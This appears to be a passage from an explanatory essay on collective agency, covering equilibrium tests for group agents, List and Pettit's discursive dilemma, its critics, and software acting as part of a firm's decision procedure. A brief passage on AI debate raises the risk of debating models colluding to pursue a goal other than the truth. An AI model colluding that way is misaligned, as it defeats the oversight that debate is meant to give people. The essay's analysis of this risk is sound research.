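A_c × q_c − B_c × q_c² − D_c × Q².

If each country chooses a best response, its pollution is

q_c = A_c/(2B_c) − (D_c/B_c) × Q.

To estimate the ratio D_c/B_c for a country, the researchers changed preferences only in other countries and observed how the country's pollution varied with the total. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 random interventions to predict each country's A_c/B_c from changes in the citizens' preferences, and tested it on another 500.

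The comparison covers three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen's preferences decide. The table gives the average error in predicting pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline prediction is that the intervention changes nothing.

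| | VCG | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with countries as agents | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Baseline error | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Reduction in error | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

For average values of a, b and d, the formula gives total pollution of about 8.3 before any intervention. Relative to that total, the errors under the first two rules are small, and the error under the random dictator is very large.

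The VCG result is the least surprising, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the same form as the country's utility. The single-agent description is therefore exact by design, and the remaining error comes from the network's training. Median voting does not guarantee such a match.

The random dictator rule fails because each country's goal changes with every draw. After a draw, the country does behave like a rational agent, with the preferences of the citizen it picked. But even if we know how an intervention changed the citizens' preferences, we can't predict what the country will pursue next. Similarly, a committee whose decisions depend on who is in the chair might look like one agent at every meeting but have no goal that lasts until the next.

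### How much freedom the translation has

The success under median voting is weaker evidence of agency than it looks, because the network could have fitted almost any result. Take any five pollution levels, and let Q be their total. If

A_c/B_c = 2 × (q_c + (D_c/B_c) × Q)

for each country, those levels are an equilibrium among five rational countries. The network could use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens to set each country's ratio, so in principle it could reproduce the results of any voting rule that doesn't involve chance. This includes an absurd rule under which each country's pollution depended only on what its neighbour's citizens wanted.

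A stricter test would let each country's utility function depend only on its own citizens. VCG would still pass, because each country's utility function is the sum of its own citizens' utilities. Comparing the model with a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming any agents, would also help, because predicting no change is an easy baseline to beat.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) found a similar problem in research on neural networks, where causal abstraction is a popular way to show that a network uses a particular algorithm. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they matched untrained language models with random weights perfectly to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence.

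Their theorem is about neural networks, but an analyst who studies companies could make the same mistake. Jørgensen and colleagues put almost no restrictions on ω and argue that any further ones should come from the context, so the analyst has to supply them. She should choose a simple translation before she sees the results, be able to explain it in ordinary terms, and test it on interventions that she didn't use to build it. If she needs a complicated formula to translate each department's bonus scheme into "what the company wants", the apparent goal may come mostly from the formula rather than from the company.

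### Parts that never respond

Sometimes an analyst can rule out a collective agent without building the simple model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a decision-maker in the simple model can't be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

1. The simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
2. The translation of what the decision-maker observes loses no information, so different observations in the detailed model remain different in the simple one.
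3. The parts that make up the decision-maker have fixed policies, which stay the same whatever changes elsewhere.

To see why, take any two situations in the simple model. By the first condition, somebody could bring about a counterpart of each in the detailed model. The parts follow the same policies in both counterparts, so they respond to each observation the same way. Since the translation keeps distinct observations distinct, the decision-maker in the simple model must also respond to each observation the same way in both situations. Its policy therefore never changes, so the non-triviality condition fails.

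The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a clerk always charges companies a high rent and families a low one, but the simple model records only that somebody applied. If the share of applicants that are companies rises from 30% to 70%, the share of high rents rises by the same amount. The office then seems to have changed its policy in the simple model, even though the clerk is still following the same rule.

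The theorem would apply to a chain of fixed programs whose output goes to staff who follow a manual exactly. The chain isn't an agent in this sense, however complicated it is, as long as nobody can change the programs or the manual. Adding a vendor who retrains one program every quarter violates the third condition, so the theorem no longer rules out an agent, but it doesn't establish that there is one. The manager and the software with their two formats both respond to changes, but they don't form one agent.

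Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results of this kind could help with safety methods such as AI debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question. The method depends on the debaters not colluding to pursue a goal other than the truth. But this theorem offers very limited reassurance, because debaters that are still learning from each other don't have fixed policies.

### A test that needs only records

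All the examples so far require interventions or a causal model. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, instead looks for *synergy*, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. If somebody tosses two coins, we can't learn whether they match by looking at only one, but we can by looking at both.

Riedl gave groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses or the size of the group. The only feedback after each round was whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents responded in the same way, the total would keep overshooting, so they had to behave differently from one another to succeed.

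Riedl tested 200 groups in each of three conditions. The first had plain instructions, the second gave each agent an invented personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl found signs of synergy in all three conditions, but the guesses of three agents taken together provided significant information about the group's next error only in the third. This suggests that those groups were working more as a unit.

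Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor overlap in the information that agents provided predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better. The results were similar for several other capable models, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, largely failed to coordinate.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use methods like Riedl's whenever they claim that a group of AI systems is more than the sum of its parts. Such methods work on ordinary logs, so a company that can't experiment on its staff can still use them. But synergy measures how closely the parts depend on one another, not whether they pursue an outcome. Riedl notes that it can also appear in very simple systems, such as models of contagion. Riedl's groups also contained no people and played only one game,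 so it isn't clear what the measure would show in a benefits office.

### Trying the test on an organisation

Jørgensen and colleagues mostly model systems in equilibrium, after every member has adapted to the others. Learning programs sometimes keep adapting to one another in cycles without reaching equilibrium, and a company may reorganise before its staff have adapted to the last reorganisation. The requirement of a best response is easier to relax than the assumption of equilibrium. The letting firm's average score is 0.2 below the best available, so it would pass if the analyst tolerated a shortfall of that size. But a larger tolerance also makes it easier for unrelated members to pass as one agent.

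None of the published examples is a working organisation. The actor-critic system is a small mathematical model, the voters are invented, and Jørgensen and colleagues only suggest how to apply the test to groups of language models. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. In their hypothetical example, moderation programs on a social network together shift users' political views, although each program's only goal is to increase engagement or remove unwanted posts.

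An investigator can still borrow the central idea by looking for changes about which the two models disagree. Suppose that a regulator wants to know whether a lender acts as one agent in pursuit of profit. Its sales team earns a bonus for each loan, and its risk team loses part of its bonus for each default. Two changes would be especially informative:

- **A change that matters to the company but not to either team.** The government starts paying the lender £500 for each loan to a small business, but the teams' bonuses stay the same. A single agent that pursued profit would lend more to small businesses. Two teams that pursued their own bonuses would carry on as before.
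- **A change that matters to a team but hardly affects the company.** The lender doubles the risk team's penalty for defaults, at a trivial cost to its profit. A single agent that pursued profit would lend as before, while a risk team that pursued its own bonus would reject more applicants.

The adaptation window also affects which group counts as the agent. If lending to small businesses doesn't change for three months and then rises because the board has rewritten the bonuses, the two teams alone didn't act as one agent pursuing profit, but the lender including its board may have.

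## When an organised group has attitudes of its own

Before a lender's board can change its teams' bonuses, its members must settle what the lender should pursue and what is happening in its markets. They will often disagree, but the lender needs one answer to each question in order to act. According to the theory of group agency, a group that reliably reaches such answers can have beliefs and goals of its own, sometimes including ones that none of its members hold.

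### What the theory asks of a group

List sets three conditions for being an agent: it must have representational states, which encode how it takes things to be; it must have motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be; and it must be able to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. For example, a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants some goes to the kitchen. In the letting firm, the demand figures that staff treat as settled could be a representational state and the firm's target a motivational one, provided the staff act on both.

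People can act together without forming a group that has attitudes of its own. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes strangers on a beach who form a chain into the water to save a drowning child. They share a goal and a plan, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what those particular people would have thought of. A company, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do in situations nobody planned for, and those procedures keep working when the staff change. For similar reasons, List does not count workers on strike or villagers who build something together as group agents.

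The philosopher Peter French gave an early account of such procedures in 1979. As Fourie summarises it, a corporation has an *internal decision structure* with two parts: a flow chart of positions and levels of authority, and rules for making corporate decisions. Together they turn the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation. Suppose one director of the letting firm votes for higher rents because he wants a dividend, and another because she wants to impress the chair. If the vote follows the rules, French would say the firm has decided to raise rents, although neither director's private motive is the firm's reason.

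Manuel Velasquez objected that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. Pettit can accept much of this, because he holds that human groups act only through people who knowingly play their parts, unlike ant colonies, whose members behave more or less mechanically. The people needn't be willing, so someone who takes a job to avoid starving still helps to make up the company.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues against the simpler theory that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. The philosopher Anthony Quinton had argued in the 1970s that to call the industrial working class determined to resist anti-union laws is just to say that all or most industrial workers are. Pettit replies that every subset of workers with a majority view would then count as a further agent. Other philosophers require the members to know of and respond to one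 another's intentions, which excludes most of those subsets. But Pettit points out that such a group could still adopt whatever view most members held at the time, so its views might contradict one another.

### A committee that contradicts itself

Suppose head office asks Ana, Ben and Cara to set the rents for a new building. Their policy is to raise the rent if demand is strong and competitors are full, and otherwise to keep it the same.

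| | Is demand strong? | Are competitors full? | Raise the rent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member applies the policy correctly. But if the committee decides every question by majority vote, it will hold that demand is strong, that competitors are full, and that the rent should stay where it is, a combination its own policy rules out. This happens because different majorities accept the two premises, and only Ana belongs to both.

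The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found the same pattern in courts. For example, most judges on a panel may think that a valid contract existed, and most may think that the defendant's behaviour would have breached it, but only a minority may think both and so find the defendant liable. List and Pettit (2002) generalise this into the *discursive dilemma* in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. A group can't be sure of both following its members' majority view on every question and keeping its own views consistent.

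A group's views on the premises and its view on the conclusion can be further apart than in the rent committee. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, although two out of three accept each premise.

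A group can face the dilemma even if it never votes on several linked questions at once. Pettit imagines a political party that decides in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September its members vote on whether to increase other spending, and most may favour doing so even though the earlier decisions leave no money for it. Any organisation that keeps a record of its decisions and has to stand by them will face cases like this.

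How often these contradictions arise depends on the members. If demand is strong, competitors are full, and each member of the rent committee judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, the committee will contradict itself in about one vote out of ten.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Write P for "demand is strong" and Q for "competitors are full". Under the committee's policy, a vote to raise the rent is a vote for "P and Q". They want the group's judgments to have three properties:

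- *Completeness*: for every proposition under discussion, the group accepts either it or its negation.
- *Consistency*: the group never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- *Deductive closure*: the group accepts whatever follows from the judgments it has accepted, if it is among the propositions under discussion.

They place three conditions on the procedure that turns members' judgments into the group's:

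- *Universal domain*: it works for every combination of judgments that members might have, as long as each member's own judgments have the three properties above.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that when a group of two or more people has to judge P, Q, "P and Q" and "not both P and Q", no procedure meets all three conditions and always produces judgments with all three properties.

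The rent committee example is enough to prove the result for three people. Ana and Ben accept P, Ana and Cara accept Q, and Ben and Cara accept "not both". Each proposition has two supporters, so by anonymity and systematicity the committee must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts all three, the first two imply "P and Q", which contradicts the third. If it rejects all three, then by completeness it must accept "P and Q", because it has rejected "not both". But "P and Q" implies P, which the committee has rejected.

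For larger odd-numbered groups, we can add people in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to P, one to Q and one to "not both", so the argument still works. In an even-numbered group, half the members may accept "P and Q" and the other half its negation. The group must then accept both "P and Q" and its negation, or neither, and either would break one of the requirements.

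Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. A committee might have good reasons for treating a question about demand differently from a question about what to do. Most practical ways of avoiding the impossibility result give up this condition, at least in part.

### What each way out costs

Majority views can be consistent if the members' own views happen to fit a certain pattern. Suppose that Cara rejects both premises instead of only the first. If the three line up in the order Ana, Ben, Cara, then on every question the people who answer yes are all at one end. Ben is in the middle, so the majority agrees with him on every question, and his views are consistent. List proved that the same holds for any odd number of people who can be lined up in this way. Discussion may bring members' views into such an order, but a group can't rely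 on it.

Letting Ana decide everything would also keep the committee consistent, but it would violate anonymity. Pettit also remarks that such a group might be a single agent, Ana, with other people acting on her wishes. Companies more often give their directors limited power to resolve contradictions, and shareholders can overturn the directors' decisions.

A third possibility is to require more than a simple majority. With k propositions to decide, counting each proposition and its negation as one, the group avoids contradiction if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any one accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts all of them, and that member's views are consistent. The rent committee has three propositions to decide, so more than two-thirds of its members, and therefore all three, would have to agree. In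 the example they agree on nothing, so the committee would reach no judgment, even about whether to leave the rent alone. A group that works like this may be unable to get much done.

The *premise-based procedure* is more practical. The committee takes majority votes on demand and on competitors, then applies its policy to the results to set the rent, regardless of how members would vote on the rent itself. It therefore raises the rent against Ben and Cara's wishes. The worker-owners would buy the safety guard even though all three oppose it.

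Whether this makes for better decisions depends on the market. If each member again judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, the committee makes the right decision this often:

| State of the market | Premise-based procedure | Majority vote on the rent |
|---|---|---|
| Demand strong, competitors full | 80% | 70% |
| Only one of the two | 91% | 93% |
| Neither | 99% | Over 99% |

Voting on each premise separately works better than voting on the rent directly when the rent should go up, because in a direct vote a member who is wrong about either premise would vote against the rise. It works slightly worse when the rent should stay the same, so a firm that loses a lot of money by charging too much might prefer the direct vote.

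To use the procedure, the group must also agree on what counts as a premise. Ben might be more certain that a rise would be a mistake than he is about demand, and base his view of demand on that. List and Pettit see no general way to settle such disputes.

Pettit's preferred illustration is a *straw-vote procedure*, in which members vote provisionally on each question as it comes up. They adopt the result if it fits the earlier votes. If it doesn't, they identify the smallest set of conflicting votes and discuss which to give up. The rent committee would accept that demand is strong and that competitors are full, then find that its vote against raising the rent conflicts with both. It could reverse that vote or reject one of the premises.

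This feedback lets members correct a bad premise, which the premise-based procedure doesn't allow. But it takes time, and it fails if Ana, Ben and Cara all refuse to change their votes. Pettit accepts that such a group might have to dissolve. The group can't always abandon its earlier decisions instead, because nobody would then take its commitments seriously.

### Why the attitudes belong to the group

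The premise-based procedure shows most clearly why we can't infer a group's attitudes from its members' attitudes one question at a time. Ana, Ben and Cara's committee raises the rent, although only Ana favours a rise. In a second committee, the three hold the same views on the rent, but Cara opposes the rise for Ben's reason, that competitors have empty flats. A majority then rejects the premise that competitors have none, and the rent stays the same. Someone who knew only what each member thought about the rent couldn't tell the two committees apart.

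In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit describe a group's judgments as depending on its members' judgments "set-wise" but not "proposition-wise". The members' judgments on all the questions together may fix the group's judgments, with no group spirit involved, even though their judgments on any one question may not fix the group's judgment on that question.

List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) goes further and concludes that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that this doesn't follow. The rent committee example supports the criticism, because an outsider who knows the rule and the members' votes on the two premises can predict the decision every time. The discursive dilemma shows that the group's view on a question can't always be inferred from the members' views on that question alone,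 but it doesn't rule out inferring it from all their judgments and the procedure.

The straw vote is harder to predict in this way, because the votes don't determine which one the members will give up. Even so, an observer who knew enough about Ana, Ben and Cara might predict their discussion too. The better reason to speak of the group's attitudes may be that they persist when its members change. If Cara leaves and her replacement inherits minutes saying that demand is strong, the committee will work from them until somebody reopens the question. An observer can still explain the committee's decisions by its view of demand, without having to construct a new explanation from the attitudes of the new member and the others.

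### Functionalism and interpretivism

People who ascribe beliefs to groups disagree about what makes the ascription true. On a *functionalist* account, a state is a belief because of what it does: evidence produces it, contrary evidence removes it, and it combines with goals to produce action. The minute about demand would count as a belief if new figures would lead the committee to withdraw it and staff relied on it to decide when to refurbish the flats, but not if everyone ignored it.

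Pettit argues that integrated groups have the functional marks of an agent, and he finds no good reason to dismiss these marks as mere appearance. He sees nothing inherently mental about the biological material of a brain, so he does not accept that mental states must occur in inherently mental material. He also argues that a group's judgments get their meaning from the words in which its members express them. This answers the objection that something such as natural selection or training must fix what a belief is about.

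On an *interpretivist* account, to have beliefs is to be interpretable as having them. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen applies this approach to organisations, as Dennett applied it to chess computers. On this account, a company has beliefs and goals if outsiders can make good sense of what it does only by ascribing them to it, and by criticising it when those beliefs and goals conflict. Nobody has to find an inner state that corresponds to each belief. Pettit describes Tollefsen's work as an alternative broadly congenial to his own.

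The two accounts can disagree about a subsidiary whose parent company secretly dictates every decision. Its customers may predict it very well by ascribing goals to it, which is all that a simple interpretivist account requires. Pettit considers the requirement that an agent's behaviour come from its own internal organisation and not from remote control. He thinks integrated groups meet it, but the subsidiary would not. The functionalist question of where the behaviour comes from is more useful to somebody who wants to change what the subsidiary does, because the answer identifies the parent as the one making the decisions.

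List's argument that group agents are real is closer to scientific practice than to either account of the mind. Economists explain firms, and political scientists explain states, as agents with beliefs and goals. List argues that if we need a property to explain how something behaves, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property, much as we have reason to think gravity is real. Disagreement inside the group doesn't count against this as long as we still need to refer to the group as a whole to explain its behaviour. But the argument depends on the explanation being indispensable, and modelling a firm as a profit-maximiser may be only convenient.

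### What to look for in an organisation

Pettit's 2023 paper gives five elements of group agency: flexible pursuit of goals, members' acquiescence, an authorised spokesperson, a "constructed voice" (a procedure that replaces a single person's say-so), and the capacity to make commitments. An investigator can look for evidence of each in ordinary records.

The most revealing records are of conflicts between new decisions and old ones. If the letting firm's directors promised long leases in spring and voted in autumn to sell half the buildings, it matters whether anyone noticed the conflict and whether anyone had the authority to settle it. A firm that regularly notices and repairs such conflicts behaves like Pettit's integrated groups. If each department keeps its own version of what the firm has decided, and nobody can say which version counts, the firm probably has no view on the question,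 even if every department does.

Unplanned events provide evidence about a group's flexibility. After a flood, staff who follow an agreed procedure for setting priorities give better evidence of group agency than staff who each improvise sensibly, as the people on the beach did. The evidence is stronger if the priorities stay the same when the managers change. The staff must also know roughly what they are contributing to. On Pettit's account, someone who follows instructions without foreseeing that this helps the group act would hardly count as a member.

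A group's commitments limit its excuses for failing to act as it said it would. A person who says she wants something and then fails to pursue it can plead that she misread her own mind or that she has since changed it. Pettit argues that a group can't use the first excuse. Its members have agreed to act on what its authorised spokesperson announces, so announcing an intention gives the group that intention. The group can also give up the second excuse by making a pledge, such as a promise by the letting firm not to raise rents for a year.

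This depends on whether members act on the announcements. If the letting firm declares that it wants stable rents while staff earn bonuses for raising them, the declaration does not settle what the firm wants. Pettit himself allows that a group has attitudes nobody has voiced, and that some of them have to be inferred from its behaviour. An investigator should therefore compare a mission statement with the firm's decisions, preferably ones in which keeping to it was expensive.

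A group can lack all these signs and still reliably produce an outcome. On the assumptions given earlier, the actor-critic company in which analysts forecast profits and a manager picks the highest forecast would pass the test for a single collective agent. But it might have no procedure for resolving conflicts between its decisions and no way of committing itself to anything. It would then have a goal in the weaker sense without meeting Pettit's conditions for a group agent.

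### Members who vote strategically

A procedure for forming a group's judgments can go wrong if members misreport their own. In their book, List and Pettit suggest two ways of making members prefer to be sincere. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, argues that neither can be expected to work in practice. Moen concludes that social explanations do better without group agents, because groups consist of people who interact strategically.

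Under the premise-based procedure, Ben can see that the rent committee is about to approve a rise he opposes. He thinks demand is strong, but if he votes that it is weak, the premise fails by two votes to one and the rent stays the same. The minutes then record that demand is weak, although two of the three members think it is strong. As Moen argues in an earlier paper, members often have reason to misreport their beliefs about matters they care less about in order to win on matters they care more about. The group may then form false beliefs, and treating it as an agent won't help us explain or predict what it does.

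Ben had a reason to lie only because the committee used the procedure that was supposed to give the group a mind of its own, instead of voting directly on the rent. His lie also restores the outcome that a direct vote would have produced. If members care only about the rent and vote strategically, we can predict the decision from what most of them want on that question, and the group's apparent independence from its members disappears.

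This objection seems most damaging for committees that make one important decision and then disband. It is weaker for organisations that have to bear the consequences of their recorded judgments. If the committee records that demand is weak, the firm may postpone its refurbishments and offer discounts. Ben may dislike both, which gives him a reason to vote honestly, at least on premises that affect many later decisions. If he lies anyway and staff act on the minute, the committee's recorded belief still helps to predict the discounts, although it is false and Ben doesn't share it.

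An investigator can check which case she is dealing with. If the letting firm's recorded view of demand swings depending on the upcoming decision, members are probably adjusting the premises to suit their conclusions, and she should study the members. If the record changes when the figures change and guides several unrelated decisions, she will learn more from the record than from the members.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same theorem. Moen (2024), in *Collective agency and positive political theory*, notes that positive political theorists, who explain politics through the choices of individuals, usually take aggregation problems to show that groups aren't rational decision-makers. List and Pettit take them to show that we need group agents to explain what groups do. The theorem only shows that no procedure can meet certain combinations of requirements, so it supports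 neither conclusion. Finding out whether parliaments or companies reach a workable compromise requires studying those institutions.

In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) question how common group agents of this kind are. They argue that List and Pettit's axioms don't naturally describe how groups form judgments, and they draw attention to the effects of deliberation. If Ben and Cara change their minds during the discussion, the committee may never reach a vote in which the dilemma arises.

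### Useful descriptions and real agents

Other critics accept that groups often behave coherently but see no need for an agent besides the members. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig analyses a group's action as one event to which several individuals contribute. On his account, they share an intention when each of them intends that they do something together under a shared plan. When a company signs a contract, somebody signs it in a role that the others accept. This analysis fits the beach rescue well. It seems to fit the worker-owners less well, because none of them wants the pay sacrifice that their procedure selects. But Ludwig could say that each of them intends to go along with whatever the procedure selects. Pettit's account of members' acquiescence is similar, so the two philosophers may differ little in what they would predict.

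Someone who starts with individuals can also explain more easily how groups begin. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points to a puzzle in Pettit's theory, on which a set of people becomes an agent by undertaking to reason as a group. The puzzle is that only an agent, it seems, could undertake anything. A natural answer is that the members don't have to take the first step as a group. Founders can write down a procedure, and each employee can accept it separately when she takes the job.

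Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, rejects the idea of group agents altogether. Spiegel prefers the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account, in which early humans learned to hunt with partners towards a common goal and later to follow the norms of larger cultures. People who hunt an antelope together have synchronised their intentions, whereas people who run to the same shelter in a storm have only separate goals. On Spiegel's reading, though, the synchronised intentions belong to the individual hunters, and talk of a "we" that acts is shorthand.

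Spiegel uses an analogy with gases to answer the argument that group agents make for simpler explanations. The laws of thermodynamics are simpler than a description of every particle, but we can derive them from statistical mechanics, and their simplicity doesn't show that anything exists beyond the particles. Moen (2023) also relies on a principle of parsimony in asking whether group agents are real or fictional. But the gas analogy also supports List, because a gas has a real temperature even though that temperature depends entirely on its particles. A company might likewise have goals that depend entirely on its people.

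Spiegel also objects that the impossibility theorem doesn't require a group mind. When majority voting produces a contradiction, we could equally say that the people have failed to form a group, or they could relax the conditions until they get a result they can accept. List and Pettit's own solutions also relax conditions, so this is less of an alternative than it appears. The disagreement is about how to describe the result, which Spiegel treats as an output that individuals have agreed to go along with and List and Pettit treat as the group's own judgement.

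The dispute matters more in practice when somebody wants to punish a company. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook about five billion dollars over privacy violations. Spiegel argues that such a fine can fall on employees and investors who knew nothing, while the people who made the decisions escape. List and Pettit argue in their book that holding a group responsible gives its members a reason to change how it works, and that individuals can be held responsible as well. A regulator can find out who bears the cost, and whether the company changes its procedures afterwards, without first deciding whether Facebook exists over and above its staff.

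## Whether an algorithm can be part of a group agent

The group agents discussed so far have had only people as members. Suppose Cara leaves the rent committee, and the letting firm gives her work to software that uses online adverts to estimate whether competitors are full. The software could be a tool that Ana and Ben use, part of the procedure that forms the committee's judgements, or a member with attitudes of its own. The committee might set the same rents in each case. But somebody who wants different rents has to persuade Ana and Ben if the software is only a tool, whereas changing the software may be enough if it is part of the procedure.

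### Three ways to replace Cara

Ana and Ben still agree that demand is strong, but only Ana thinks that competitors are full. Because two people now vote, the firm adds a rule that a tie counts as a no.

If the software is a tool, it gives Ana and Ben an estimate, and they vote as they see fit. If it is part of the procedure, its estimate counts as the committee's judgement about competitors, whatever Ana and Ben think. If it is a member, it takes over Cara's vote on every question and casts it according to its own model of the market and its own aims.

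An observer can recognise a tool by keeping Ana's and Ben's judgements the same and changing the software's estimate.

| Software's role | Estimate: competitors are full | Estimate: competitors have empty flats |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Rent stays the same | Rent stays the same |
| Part of the procedure | Rent rises | Rent stays the same |
| Member with one vote | Rent rises | Rent stays the same |

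The tool makes no difference here because Ben doesn't believe it. If he had believed it, the rent would have risen, but only because his judgement had changed.

This test can give too favourable a result for an organisation whose staff approve whatever the software proposes. Formally, the software affects decisions only through the staff's judgements, but they aren't really judging anything. An auditor could check for this by inserting a few wrong estimates that Ana and Ben have the information to correct. If they never correct one, it would be more accurate to treat the software as part of the procedure.

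The table can't show whether the software is a member or only part of the procedure, because either would affect the rent directly. To tell which it is, the observer has to examine the software by itself and ask whether it meets List's conditions for being an agent. If competitors move their adverts to another website, a program that only counts adverts on the old site will report from then on that competitors are full. Cara would have noticed that this didn't match the vacancies she heard about, and looked for better evidence. If head office had begun to prefer long tenancies to high rents, she would probably have voted against more rises. Software that did these things without anyone reconfiguring it would have a much better claim to membership than the advert counter. If the vendor has to reconfigure it each time, the firm has in effect given the vendor a vote.

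A member should also be able to help repair contradictions. When the committee's straw votes conflict, a person can say which of her votes she would give up and vote accordingly next month, but the advert counter can do neither.

The committee's success rate reveals little about the software's role. Suppose that Ana and Ben each judge competitors correctly 80% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the software's estimate settles the question, the committee is right 90% of the time. If the software has one vote out of three, the committee is right with probability

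0.8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.928,

or about 93% of the time. It would take many decisions to tell these rates apart. Even then, an advert counter with a vote would do exactly as well as an equally accurate member.

Companies have already given software seats on their boards. Bana and Julka (2026) report in *The rise of AI board members* that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI system as a board member with voting rights in 2025. A vote makes the system at least part of the fund's procedure, but it doesn't show that the system has attitudes. International Holding Company, based in Abu Dhabi, appointed a non-voting AI observer called Aiden Insight. If the directors make up their own minds, Aiden Insight is a tool, however sophisticated. Most jurisdictions require directors to be natural persons, but such laws determine who can hold the office, not whether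 software has beliefs.

### What a company can believe without its employees

List and Pettit hold that a group agent's attitudes and actions depend entirely on what its members contribute. Software that is part of the procedure creates a difficulty for this view, because the software, rather than Ana's and Ben's judgements, determines whether the committee takes competitors to be full.

Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020), in *Hybrid collective intentionality*, reject List and Pettit's claim. Some of their cases involve no software, including one from the philosopher Brian Epstein about the board that sets subway fares for the Massachusetts Bay Transport Authority. The board can make decisions only after a parliamentarian, who isn't a member, has gavelled it into session. If every member favours a fare rise but the parliamentarian hasn't done this, the board has decided nothing, even if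 the members think it has.

List and Pettit can explain some cases of this kind. In another of Epstein's examples, shareholders' votes count in proportion to the shares they own. List and Pettit could say that the shareholdings affect the result through the shareholders' own habits of counting votes, which are part of what members contribute. This reply doesn't work for the gavel, because the board members may think and behave the same way whether or not the meeting is in session. One could call the parliamentarian a member after all, but then the authority couldn't decide for itself who sits on its board.

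A company can also get a whole attitude from outside. Its lawyers may take a position on its behalf that is too complicated for anyone at the company to understand, and it would still be the company's position. Or an electricity company may track its customers' accounts with an automated system. To find out what the company believes about a customer's balance, we would check the system's records, since its employees may know nothing about her.

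Machines can also carry out a group's actions. An airport's security organisation may have doors that close automatically when a passenger sets off an alarm. A door has no mind, but Brouwer and colleagues argue that its closing can be an intentional action of airport security, because it is how the organisation acts on its evidence to pursue its goals. They call it *hybrid collective intentionality* when non-human parts help produce a group's attitudes and actions.

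Brouwer and colleagues find it arbitrary to treat a machine as an extension of the person who uses it when the machine does a job that a person used to do. On this alternative view, a metal detector is an extension of the guard who operates it, and every machine is a tool in the sense above. Suppose Starbucks believes it is time to expand into Namibia because the head of the relevant division believes so. Starbucks then adopts planning software that gives the same verdicts, and a policy of following them. Brouwer and colleagues say Starbucks still has the belief, but now because of the software.

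If Starbucks replaced everyone with algorithms, it might still be an agent. On the suggested definition, it would be a *collective* agent only if some of its parts were themselves agents and their being agents helped explain what the whole did. Three advert counters in place of Ana, Ben and Cara would therefore not make up a group agent, although they might be parts of a single machine that was an agent.

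### Interpreting a company

These cases show that software can affect what a company believes, but they don't show how to find out what it believes. Brouwer and colleagues develop a theory that began with the philosopher David Lewis. On this theory, an agent's real attitudes are the ones an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it. The interpreter knows all the physical facts and looks for the beliefs and desires that best make sense of the agent's actions, given its evidence.

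We know roughly what counts as evidence and as action for a person, because people have similar senses and bodies. Companies differ from one another much more. At an airline, the catering manager's opinions about breakfast cereal may be evidence for the company, while the aeroplane buyer's opinions about it are not. If Uber installs rain sensors so that it can raise its prices when it rains, their signals are evidence for Uber even though sensors have no beliefs.

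The interpreter therefore has to work out which events count as the company's evidence and actions at the same time as she works out which beliefs and desires connect them. Other things being equal, the best interpretation is the one that makes the company most rational. In the letting firm, the belief about competitors could lie in Ana's and Ben's opinions or in the software's estimate. If rents, discounts and advertising all follow the estimate even when Ana and Ben disagree with it, the estimate is the better candidate for the company's belief.

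Deborah Tollefsen's interpretivism does not specify which facts inside a company give it its beliefs. Brouwer and colleagues' version is more useful to an investigator because it identifies states that she can change. If she changes an estimate within the firm and the firm's discounts stay the same, that estimate is probably not what gives the firm the belief.

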